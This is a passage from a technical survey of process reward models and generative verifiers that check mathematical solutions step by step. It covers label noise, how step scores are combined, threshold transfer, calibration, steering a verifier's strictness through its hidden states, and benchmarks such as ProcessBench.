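Developers often tune a PRM by using it to pick the best of several solutions and counting how often the chosen one has the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this pushes PRMs towards judging the final answer rather than the steps. A PRM can lose points in such a test for correctly giving a low score to a solution that has the right answer but contains a false step.

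The position of the lowest step score shows signs of this drift. In four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. Human experts tend to find the first error much earlier. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors on olympiad problems fall in steps 1 to 5.

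ProcessBench also contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer and at least one wrong step. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2 percent of them, compared with 28.2 percent for the one trained on PRM800K. When PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on the team's own continuation labels averaged 65.9 percent right answers, slightly ahead of the one trained on human labels, at 64.9 percent. Neither beat a simple majority vote, at 66.2 percent. Still, a developer who looked only at this second test would have chosen the labels that produce a PRM worse at finding errors.

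### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by keeping a solution for training only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where its first error was, which they did for only about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on that 40 percent clearly beat one trained on all the continuation labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. On a larger filtered set of 1.5 million solutions, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues had found little difference between the two before filtering, and they suggest that noise had hidden it.

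Their released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, uses this filter. On OlympiadBench it accepted 85.5 percent of correct solutions and located the first error in 55.7 percent of incorrect ones, a large improvement on every row of the table above. But requiring agreement can't remove mistakes that both methods make. If the judge overlooks a false step and the completer repairs it, the step keeps its positive label.

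*Athena* (2025) uses a similar filter: it labels each step with two completers, one weak and one strong, and keeps only the steps that get the same label from both. This should help because a strong completer is more likely to reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and a weak one is more likely to fail from a sound step. A wrong step that both can easily repair would still be kept and labeled correct.

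Sampling more continuations does not make the step labels reliable. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from eight continuations with human labels on part of PRM800K, using seven different completers. The two sets of labels matched on only 61.0 to 66.5 percent of steps, and they report that agreement stays poor regardless of the completer's ability or the number of samples. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of the chance of success from a step, but that chance does not measure whether the step is correct.

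Their first correction deals with errors that a continuation later repairs. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step in question, and if it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, this would count the continuation that noticed the wrong sign as a failure, but probably not the one in which two errors canceled, because that one never revised anything. With this correction, label accuracy rose to between 66.7 and 71.0 percent, depending on the completer and the judge.

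Xie and colleagues then train a PRM on the corrected labels, use it to rescore the training steps, replace any label that differs from its score by more than a set amount, and train again. They argue that little noise remains after the correction, so a strong disagreement probably means that the label is wrong. But by their own measurements, about three labels in ten still disagree with human judgment. Even so, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated training. The improvement was uneven on OlympiadBench, where location accuracy rose from 12.6 to 35.8 percent but the pass rate on correct solutions stayed at about 60 percent.

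### Learning step scores from final answers alone

Jia and colleagues discard step labels and train only on whether the final answer is right. Their PRM gives each prefix of the solution a probability that it already contains an error. A pooling rule combines these into one probability for the whole solution, and training compares that probability with whether the final answer was right.

Since one error makes a solution wrong, the step scores can be pooled by taking the highest error probability, p. A model trained with this rule soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can predict the outcome from it without learning where the error occurred. The replacement is a weighted average, Σ wₜpₜ, in which the weight wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α). When α is small, the highest probabilities dominate. With α = 0.1, a prefix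 with p = 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with p = 0.1. But every prefix keeps some weight, so the model has to give all of them sensible scores.

Jia and colleagues prove that the true step labels uniquely minimize this loss if α is small enough and the data meet a mild condition. The proof assumes that the label on each whole solution is correct. In their experiments, that label records whether the final answer is correct, so a solution with a right answer and a false step trains the model to score the false step as correct. The ProcessBench counts for MATH suggest that such examples are not rare.

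*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without human step labels or known answers, by distilling a language model's ability to evaluate steps. This PRM beat a language model prompted as a judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels.

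### Combining the scores

Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the step scores of a solution. The three common ways to combine them are:

- product: s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ
- minimum: the lowest of the n scores
- last step: sₙ.

The ProcessBench procedure reports the first step that scores below a threshold. This implicitly uses the minimum, because the procedure accepts a solution exactly when its lowest step score reaches the threshold. The table applies the three rules to invented scores.

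| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps, all scored 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 steps, one scored 0.55 and the rest 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 5 steps, the third scored 0.20 and the rest 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the product rejects all three solutions, the minimum rejects only the third, and the last step accepts all three.

Multiplying the step scores is the right rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps are not independent. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM to produce scores of this kind. It predicts h(t), the probability that the solution enters a wrong state at step t given that it has not done so before, and the product of the terms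 1 − h(t) is the probability that it never does. But they define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so their product estimates the chance of a right answer rather than the chance that every step is valid.

Multiplying step scores makes no sense for an ordinary PRM trained on continuations, because each score already estimates the chance of eventual success. If that chance is 80 percent after each of five steps, the product is 0.33, even though the chance never fell below 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score selected solutions best for such models, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. They add that relying on the last step departs from what a PRM is for. The verifier then assesses the answer, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning is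 sound.

Using the lowest step score as the verdict ignores how small doubts add up. If thirty steps each have a 99 percent chance of being correct given that the earlier ones are, the solution has a 26 percent chance of containing an error, but its lowest score is 0.99. Xie and colleagues use the mean score to choose among solutions for most of the PRMs they compare. The mean can work for ranking, but it is an even worse test of correctness than the minimum. It would give 0.94 to a 30-step solution with 29 scores of 0.97 and one of zero.

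### Why long solutions fail more often

A PRM that rejects a solution whenever any step scores below the threshold has more chances to wrongly reject a long solution. If each sound step has probability f of scoring below the threshold, independently of the others, a sound solution with n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False rejections per sound step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
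|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 74.0% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

If a process reward model rejects 1 percent of sound steps, a sound 30-step solution has only a 74 percent chance of passing. To pass 95 percent of such solutions, the model would have to reject fewer than 2 sound steps in 1,000.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 85.5 percent of the correct OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, but these solutions average only 8.7 steps. If false rejections were independent and equally likely at every step, the model would have about a 1.8 percent chance of a false rejection at each step and would accept only about 58 percent of correct 30-step solutions. False rejections are probably not independent, since an unusual method or notation can lower many scores in the same solution, so the true figure could be quite different.

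An accepted long solution is less likely to be correct than an accepted short one, even if the PRM detects wrong steps equally well at any length, because a generator has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. This lowers the base rate of correct solutions, but acceptance can be equally strong evidence at any length. Suppose the PRM passes each sound step with probability 0.99 and a wrong step with probability m. It accepts a 30-step solution with one wrong step with probability m × 0.99²⁹, and a fully sound one with probability 0.99³⁰. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is 0.99/m, and it would be the same for 5 steps or 100.

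The number of steps also depends on formatting. Zheng and colleagues found that some generators break their solutions into many short fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so they had a language model divide all the solutions more evenly. Without a similar adjustment, moving the line breaks can change the product or minimum of the step scores even if the mathematics stays the same.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

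A developer usually tunes a threshold by trying many values on labelled solutions and keeping the one with the best score. For two Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on the other three problem sets. The table gives the results for the larger PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B.

| Problems | Pass rate on correct solutions | Location accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
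| GSM8K | 82.9% | 61.8% | 70.8 |
| MATH | 62.2% | 43.8% | 53.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.9% | 17.9% | 22.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.9% | 14.0% | 21.0 |

A threshold that passed most correct grade-school solutions rejected two thirds of the correct ones on OlympiadBench. Lowering the threshold would pass more correct solutions, but also more flawed ones. A badly placed threshold explains only part of the decline, because accuracy at locating errors fell too, which shows that the scores themselves separate sound steps from wrong ones less well on harder problems.

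Other PRMs need the opposite adjustment. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested different thresholds for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. The best threshold was above 0.5, and higher still on OlympiadBench, because the model tended to give wrong steps high scores there. On PRMBench, another test of step-level judgment, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered this model's score by 8.2 points. No general rule, such as "be stricter on hard problems", would have suited both this PRM and Skywork's.

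Scores can shift for several reasons. Longer solutions have lower minimum scores even when every step is sound. In a PRM trained on continuations, a sound step scores lower as the problem gets harder. A different generator may also make kinds of mistakes that were rare in training. Even on the problems used for tuning, the threshold with the best F1 suits a user who cares equally about the two rates. A user who needs reliable acceptances should choose a higher threshold, though more correct solutions will then fail.

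### A skipped check that scored 0.99

She, Liu and colleagues describe an error that no reasonable threshold would have caught. The problem defines an emirp as an integer whose reversed digits form a prime, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The two-digit primes begin 11, 13, 17 and 19. The first three reverse to 11, 31 and 71, which are all prime, but 19 reverses to 91, which is 7 × 13, so the answer is 19.

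Step 7 of the flawed solution identifies 19 as prime but doesn't reverse it. Step 8 goes on to 23 and rules it out as an emirp because 32 is not prime. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave step 8 a score of 0.99, and the PRM trained on PRM800K gave it 0.86. Both were among the strongest open PRMs of their size at the time.

Every calculation in step 8 is correct, but the solution reaches 23 before it has justified doing so. A verifier can detect this error only by checking step 7 for what is missing. R-PRM, built by She, Liu and colleagues, writes an analysis of the earlier steps before it scores the current one. Its score for step 8, averaged over several such analyses, was 0.05.

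In the second example, a solution takes the cube root of (12t)² and incorrectly writes 12t^(2/3) instead of 12^(2/3) × t^(2/3). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored this step 0.94, the PRM trained on PRM800K scored it 0.87, and R-PRM scored it 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would have caught the errors in both examples with the PRM trained on PRM800K, but neither error with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

These examples were chosen to show where R-PRM does better, so they don't indicate how often such errors pass. Across ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a higher average F1 than R-PRM (73.5 versus 70.4). On OlympiadBench, R-PRM located the first error in more of the flawed solutions (60.2 percent versus 55.7 percent) but accepted far fewer of the correct ones (67.8 percent versus 85.5 percent).

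### Calibration and uncertainty

If a PRM's step score is read as the chance of reaching the right answer, it is calibrated when steps scored 0.9 lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tests PRM scores this way and finds that leading PRMs often overestimate that chance.

A PRM can rank solutions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it outputs the square root of the true probability. The order of the solutions does not change, so it picks the same best solution from any group. But a step with a true probability of 25 percent gets a score of 0.5, which meets the usual threshold. Good results in choosing among solutions are therefore weak evidence that a fixed threshold is safe.

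*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses several measures of the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the PRM's score and the success rate of sampled continuations. The positive Brier score counts only the differences where the PRM's score is too high. If one PRM scores every step 0.2 too high, and another scores half the steps 0.2 too high and the rest 0.2 too low, both have a Brier score of 0.04, but their positive Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.02. The positive Brier score is more useful for someone worried about false acceptances.

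Expected calibration error sorts the scores into bins, here ten of equal width, and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighting each bin by the number of scores in it. Ten bins are too coarse for judging long solutions, because scores of 0.9 and 0.999 fall into the same bin even though thirty steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.04 and thirty at 0.999 multiply to 0.97. All these measures also use success rates from continuations as the standard, so a PRM could be perfectly calibrated by them and still give a high score to a false step that the completer usually repairs.

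A PRM can also report how uncertain its score is. A success rate from a few continuations is a rough estimate. Eight successes out of eight are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69 percent. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to output a mean μ, used as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which describes how tightly the estimate clusters around μ. Together they define a Beta distribution. In its standard form, a mean of 0.9 has a standard deviation of about 0.09 if κ is 10 and 0.03 if κ is 100. A user could then send steps with a high score but a low κ for a second check.

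Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, measured how well a verifier's uncertainty identifies its wrong verdicts. They had Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 11.2 percent of which human labellers had marked as wrong. For each step, they sampled ten written critiques, added up the probabilities of "error" and "no error" across them, and computed the entropy, which is highest when the two verdicts are equally likely. When a correct verdict was compared with an incorrect one, the incorrect one had the higher entropy 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. Two simpler measures based on the model's own probabilities did worse than chance.

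That is a modest signal for sorting verdicts that were poor. The model judged 78.6 percent of the steps correctly, while accepting every step would have been right for 88.8 percent. Entropy is also low whenever the critiques agree, so it does not flag an error that nearly all of them miss.

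## How generative verifiers decide, and why they are too lenient or too strict

Most generative verifiers have no score threshold for a user to adjust. They generate the verdict as text, like the rest of the check, and how readily they accept a solution depends on their training and the prompt. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency strictness. A verifier that is too lenient accepts flawed solutions, and one that is too strict rejects sound ones.

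### Prompting a model to check each step

The prompt usually contains the problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. The ProcessBench prompt doesn't specify how to check the solution, so a model can comply by restating a calculation and calling it correct.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give the model finished checks to imitate. In one, a solution to a compound-interest problem takes 1.0175²⁰ to be about 1.4191. The check recomputes the power, gets about 1.4148 and marks the step as incorrect. Rahman and colleagues also set a strict rule that any error or omission makes a step incorrect.

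R-PRM, from She and colleagues, judges a solution one step at a time. It reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose and the source of its data, checks that the step is consistent with the earlier ones, and tests the calculation. It then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. The step's score is the probability of "yes", averaged over ten sampled analyses. Although R-PRM writes out its reasoning, it still needs a threshold to turn this score into a verdict, as a scalar PRM does.

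### Training on human labels

A human label gives a verdict or a step number, but training a generative verifier also requires examples of written checks. She et al. had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each case from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label, which left about 289,000 training examples. The filter tests only the verdict, so an analysis that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason stays in the training set.

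They then trained the model on pairs of analyses of the same step, rewarding it for preferring the analysis with the correct verdict. This made the model stricter, although the pairs were not designed to favor rejection over acceptance. On OlympiadBench, location accuracy rose from 48.6 to 60.2 percent, while the pass rate on correct solutions fell from 77.3 to 67.8 percent. On the easier GSM8K problems, location accuracy rose by about 6 points and the pass rate fell by only 1 point.

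Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, collected expert labels on more than 40,000 solutions. They spent 80 percent of each round's labeling budget on solutions where repeated checks by the current verifier disagreed. The rest went to solutions that it judged consistently, so that experts could also correct its confident mistakes. The last stage of training used reinforcement learning with this reward:

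- −1 if the verifier accepts a flawed solution or rejects a correct one
- λᵈ otherwise, where λ is between 0 and 1 and d is the distance between the step it names and the true first error.

This rule penalizes false acceptances and false rejections equally. A developer who mainly needs reliable acceptances could increase the penalty for false acceptances.

### Training without answer keys

ScalePRM needs no human labels or known answers. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then randomly picked one written check per solution that agreed with the majority on every step. They used about 63,000 such checks to train a new verifier, also based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

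One version of the verifier was trained to give only a verdict for each step, and another to write its reasons first. The table shows the average F1 of both on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training checks | Verdicts only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checks written with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, majority on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
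| 16 checks, majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Showing the verifier the known answer helped less than step-by-step voting did. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a verifier that sees the right answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution reaches that answer and to reject sound steps when it doesn't. Their explanation is plausible, but step-by-step voting was ahead by only 1.1 points for the verdict-only version and 2.5 for the other.

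There is better evidence that voting improves on a single check. Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. Labels chosen by majority vote matched theirs on 89 percent of the steps, while labels from a single check matched on 76 percent. But voting removes only the mistakes that vary between checks, so the new verifier still learns to accept any false step that Qwen3-32B accepts in most of its checks.

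The version that wrote its reasons scored lower in every row. Written reasons make a verdict easier for a person to inspect, but in this experiment they did not make the verifier better at finding errors.

### Checks that repeat the step

Zhou and colleagues looked at what Qwen3-8B wrote when it gave wrong verdicts on ProcessBench. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The right result is x + 59, because −16 + 100 is 84. The verifier calculated −16 + 100 as 69, arrived at the same x + 44 and reported no error. Another solution expanded an equation and got a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0, where the coefficient of a² should have been −197. The verifier repeated the expansion without working through it and called the result correct.

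The same model also rejected sound steps because of how they were presented. One solution calculated a rectangle's area as 20 square yards from a length of 4 yards and a width of 5 yards. The verifier rejected this on the grounds that the diagram did not make clear which side was which, although swapping them would not change the area. Another solution calculated x² for x = √8 by squaring the rounded value 2.8284 to get 8. The verifier marked the result as correct but counted the use of a decimal as an error.

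Cases like these led Zhou and colleagues to suspect that the model leans toward a verdict before it writes the paragraph on a step, and that the paragraph mainly justifies this verdict. The examples alone can't establish that, since a model that calculates carelessly would produce similar text.

### Changing strictness from the inside

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Generative verifiers usually leave a blank line between the paragraphs that check different steps. Zhou and colleagues proposed that the hidden state at this blank line already contains the tendency to accept or reject the next step. They tested the idea in four stages:

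1. They took 500 flawed solutions with a labeled first error and had the verifier check each one 16 times.
2. They kept a solution only if at least one check accepted it and at least one identified the right step.
3. In those checks, they recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the paragraph on the wrong step.
4. They averaged the states that came before correct rejections and subtracted the average of those that came before false acceptances.

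The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that points from acceptance toward rejection. Since the accepting and rejecting checks came from the same solutions, the vector should mostly reflect what the model was about to conclude, and much less the content of the problems. A second vector, which points toward leniency, came from 500 correct solutions that the verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

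When the verifier checks a new solution, they add a multiple of one vector to the hidden state at every blank line. With h as the original state, d as the vector and α as the strength of the change, the new state is

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

The division and multiplication keep the state at its original length, so that only its direction changes. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

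On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B accepted up to 33.3 percent fewer flawed solutions with the strict vector and rejected up to 56.5 percent fewer correct solutions with the lenient vector. The effect grew smoothly with α and was concentrated around layer 22 of 36.

Steering also changed what the verifier wrote in its checks. With the strict vector, it calculated that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave x + 59 as the right result. With the lenient vector, it read the labels on the diagram and confirmed that the area was 20 square yards.

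This is good evidence that the hidden state before a paragraph influences the verdict, but weaker evidence that the written check is only a justification. The model has read the whole solution before it writes anything, so the hidden state may already contain the results of some checking. After strict steering, the model's written recalculation also produced the right values, so writing may still help it find an error if it starts out inclined to look for one. The experiment gives little reason to expect steering to expose errors the verifier always misses, because the second stage discarded every solution whose error escaped all 16 checks.

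### The trade-off, and steering only where it helps

Applying the strict vector everywhere catches more errors but rejects more correct solutions, and the lenient vector does the reverse. The strict vector can do more to make an acceptance good evidence that a solution is correct. Cutting false acceptances by a third multiplies the likelihood ratio of acceptance by 1.5 if the verifier accepts the same share of correct solutions as before. Qwen3-8B accepted 83.0 percent of the correct MATH solutions before steering, so the ratio would improve unless that share fell below about 55 percent. Cutting false rejections by 56.5 percent would raise the share to about 92.6 percent, which can improve the ratio by at most 12 percent. Even that gain would disappear if false acceptances also rose by 12 percent.

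To reduce the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer, which chooses a direction for each solution. A small neural network reads the hidden states that the verifier produces while processing the prompt and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. VerifySteer applies the strict vector if the estimate is low, the lenient vector if it is high, and neither if it is in between. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction.

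Zhou and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench and on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of solutions to recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The basic prompt is the one from ProcessBench. The strict prompt for ProcessBench tells the model to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible". This prompt did not help on Hard2Verify, where they used a different strict prompt that tells the model to act as a strict grader. The ProcessBench rates below are averages over its four sets of problems.

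| Benchmark and verifier | Setting | Pass rate on correct solutions | Location accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, Qwen3-1.7B | Basic prompt | 85.5% | 12.0% | 20.9 |
| | Strict prompt | 60.5% | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| | Strict prompt and VerifySteer | 68.8% | 19.1% | 29.7 |
| ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B | Basic prompt | 82.2% | 55.2% | 65.9 |
| | Strict prompt | 83.2% | 60.6% | 69.9 |
| | Strict prompt and VerifySteer | 83.7% | 63.7% | 72.3 |
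| Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with thinking | Basic prompt | 94.0% | 12.8% | 22.4 |
| | Strict prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% | 29.1 |
| | Strict prompt and VerifySteer | 76.2% | 21.5% | 33.4 |
| Hard2Verify, FARE-20B | Its own prompt | 76.2% | 28.5% | 41.5 |
| | Its own prompt and VerifySteer | 81.0% | 37.3% | 51.1 |

Steering improved FARE-20B the most, even though that model was already trained as a verifier, so steering can add to the benefit of training. Steering also did at least as well as majority votes over four or eight checks, while using between a seventh and a quarter of the computation.

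Some of the improvement may come from the added network. Zhou and colleagues trained it on thousands of labeled solutions, so it is in effect a second verifier whose output sets how strict the first one is. When they instead steered the verifier toward strictness on every solution, location accuracy was about as high, but the pass rate fell sharply. They also used GSM8K problems from ProcessBench to choose which layers to steer, and for Qwen3-8B they tuned the steering strength separately for easier and harder problems. The ProcessBench gains could therefore be somewhat smaller on new data.

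Location accuracy sets only a lower limit on the detection rate, so the steered Qwen3-8B's false-acceptance rate on Hard2Verify could be as high as 78.5 percent. Its pass rate is 76.2 percent, so the table doesn't establish that the model is more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one.

### Why verifiers reject sound solutions

Much false rejection comes from disagreement over how much a solution has to justify. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a, b and c are positive, a + b ≤ c, and the task is to find the minimum of

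P = (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ + 1/c⁴).

The solution assumes that a = b because the problem is symmetric in a and b, and finds the correct minimum, 297/8. Later it considers a ≠ b but asserts without proof that P is larger in that case. The verifier, OPV, rejected the step that assumes a = b, while noting that the solution returned to the assumption later.

The solution has a gap as a proof, and Wu and colleagues present it as flawed, but the gap is easy to fill. Since c ≥ a + b ≥ 2√(ab), c⁴ is at least 16a²b², and in that range P increases with c. Using a⁴ + b⁴ ≥ 2a²b² then gives P ≥ 297/8 without assuming that a = b. Wu and colleagues had told their human annotators not to count a flaw as an error if two or three sentences could easily correct it. By that standard, a reader could reasonably accept the solution, but a verifier following a strict rule against omissions, such as the one in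 the ScalePRM prompt, would reject it.

Unstated conventions cause similar disputes. If a problem asks how many natural numbers are less than 10, the answer is 9 or 10, depending on whether 0 counts. A verifier that assumes one convention will reject a sound solution that uses the other. In the OPV prompt, Wu and colleagues tell the model to consider every interpretation of an ambiguous problem and check whether the solution fits one of them.

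A verifier can also reject a valid method because it differs from the expected one, especially if the verifier has a reference solution to compare it with. Wu and colleagues instruct OPV to treat reference solutions as guides and to accept other equally valid methods and notations. If a solution tries several approaches, they instruct OPV to accept it when the conclusion is right and at least one approach is sound. This avoids rejecting a good proof because of a failed attempt beside it, but an accepted solution may therefore contain invalid steps.

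In long reasoning, models often make a mistake and fix it later, so a verifier that reports the earliest error may stop at the mistake and miss the correction. Even an ordinary solution can look wrong partway through. A student solving √(x + 2) = x may square both sides, get x = 2 or x = −1, which looks like a wrong answer, and discard −1 two lines later because it does not satisfy the original equation. Under the OPV rules, a step counts as correct if a later revision of it is accurate and reasonable, and if there are several revisions, only the last one matters. The verifier therefore has to read the whole solution before judging any step, and check the correction as carefully as the original.

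Wu and colleagues also shorten long reasoning before checking it. A language model rewrites it as a direct solution, leaving out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. This makes the solution easier to check, but a poor rewrite can omit a step, and the verifier then reports a gap that the original didn't have.

In an audit of about 674,000 solutions from a public training dataset, the verifier OPV checked each solution eight times. A solution was flagged if at least six checks reported an error. Experts reviewed 50 of the roughly 53,700 flagged solutions and judged 44 to be flawed. Two of the six sound solutions had been flagged because of poor summaries. So 12 percent of the reviewed solutions were wrongly flagged, though with only 50 cases the true share among all flagged solutions could be from about 5 to 24 percent. If 12 percent is right, about 6,400 sound solutions were flagged,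 or roughly 1 percent of all those checked.

OPV's false-rejection rate was much higher on the undergraduate problems in OPV-Bench, the test set Wu and colleagues built from their expert labels. Without a reference solution, it rejected 27.5 percent of the correct solutions there. Those solutions were probably harder to judge, since most of the labeling budget had gone to cases where the verifier's checks disagreed. The audit also required six of eight checks to report an error, a rule that rejects fewer correct solutions than a simple majority would.

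### What "if in doubt, accept" does to a verdict

An instruction about doubtful cases can change both kinds of mistake without making the verifier any better at mathematics. Suppose a verifier examines 100 correct solutions and 100 flawed ones, with these invented results:

| Impression after the check | Correct solutions | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No problem found | 80 | 20 |
| Doubtful | 18 | 40 |
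| Clear error | 2 | 40 |

If the verifier is told to accept when in doubt, it accepts 98 correct solutions and 60 flawed ones, so the likelihood ratio of acceptance is 98/60, or about 1.6. If it is told to reject when in doubt, it accepts 80 correct solutions and 20 flawed ones, and the ratio is 4. If 10 percent of all solutions were correct, an accepted solution would have about a 15 percent chance of being correct under the lenient instruction and 31 percent under the strict one.

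The effect on rejections is the opposite. Under the lenient instruction, a rejection is 20 times as likely for a flawed solution as for a correct one, because the verifier rejects only clear errors. Under the strict instruction, a rejection is only 4 times as likely for a flawed solution, and the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct ones.

Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a lenient self-check prompt, which produced the same pattern of weak acceptances and strong rejections, though the model's limited ability must also have contributed.

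Zhou and colleagues' comparison of prompts comes closer to isolating the effect of an instruction, because the model stays the same. For Qwen3-1.7B, the strict prompt lowered the average pass rate by 25 points and raised location accuracy by only 4. For Qwen3-8B, both rates improved. The strict prompt also included an instruction to recalculate, which may have helped the larger model tell sound steps from wrong ones, while the smaller model mostly became stricter.

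Greater strictness makes a verifier's acceptances more informative only if it leads the verifier to reject a larger share of the flawed solutions it would otherwise accept than of the correct ones. If a verifier rejected a random half of the solutions it would otherwise accept, its pass rate and false-acceptance rate would both halve, and the likelihood ratio of acceptance would stay the same. Wu and colleagues' results on 1,200 solutions to undergraduate problems, half of them correct, show how much this varies between verifiers. The last two columns follow from the precision and pass rate they report for a majority of eight checks made without reference solutions.

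| Verifier | Pass rate on correct solutions | False-acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.0% | 73% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 79.2% | 51% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 64.3% | 39% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0% | 26% | 2.4 |
| OPV-32B | 72.5% | 18% | 4.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 was much stricter than DeepSeek-V3, but it accepted fewer correct and fewer flawed solutions in nearly the same proportion, so its acceptances were hardly more informative. OPV-32B accepted more correct solutions than DeepSeek-R1 and less than half as many flawed ones, which a change in strictness alone could not achieve. Given a reference solution, OPV-32B still accepted 72.5 percent of the correct solutions, while its false-acceptance rate fell to about 4 percent and its likelihood ratio rose to about 19. A reference solution can therefore be very useful during a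 check. Known answers also helped in ScalePRM, though they improved on a single check less than voting did.

A developer can also let the verifier report doubt as a separate verdict instead of choosing between the two instructions. In the invented example, acceptances would keep their ratio of 4 and rejections their ratio of 20, and 58 of the 200 solutions would go to a person or a second check. Huang and Yang's verifier similarly lists justification gaps separately from critical errors, so whoever reads its report can decide how much rigor the task requires.

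## How often flawed solutions pass on human-labelled benchmarks

To measure how often a verifier accepts flawed solutions, researchers need solutions with known errors. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify provide mathematics solutions that language models wrote and experts marked. PRMBench instead plants errors in correct solutions, which is cheaper.

### How experts marked ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from four test sets, ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families write solutions. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the benchmark's base rate is artificial. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more annotators joined until three agreed.

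| Problems | Correct solutions | Flawed solutions | Flawed, but with the right answer | First three annotators agreed (correct / flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 207 | 7 | 95.9% / 66.7% |
| MATH | 406 | 594 | 94 | 91.9% / 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 161 | 85.0% / 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 241 | 759 | 259 | 80.1% / 47.8% |

About a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions (259) reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A verifier that compared only final answers would accept all of these, even if it solved every problem correctly itself.

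The labels are less certain on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. Verifiers probably struggle with those solutions too, so the benchmark may overstate their accuracy. The team also dropped a few solutions, under 1 percent, in which the annotators had found no error but the final answer was wrong. The annotators had presumably missed an error in most of these. A missed error in a solution with the right final answer would have gone undetected.

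### Pass rates and location accuracy

The table shows results for five language models prompted as verifiers and for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. Each cell gives the pass rate on correct solutions, then location accuracy on flawed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini checked each solution once. For the three open models, each verdict is the majority vote of eight checks by the same model.

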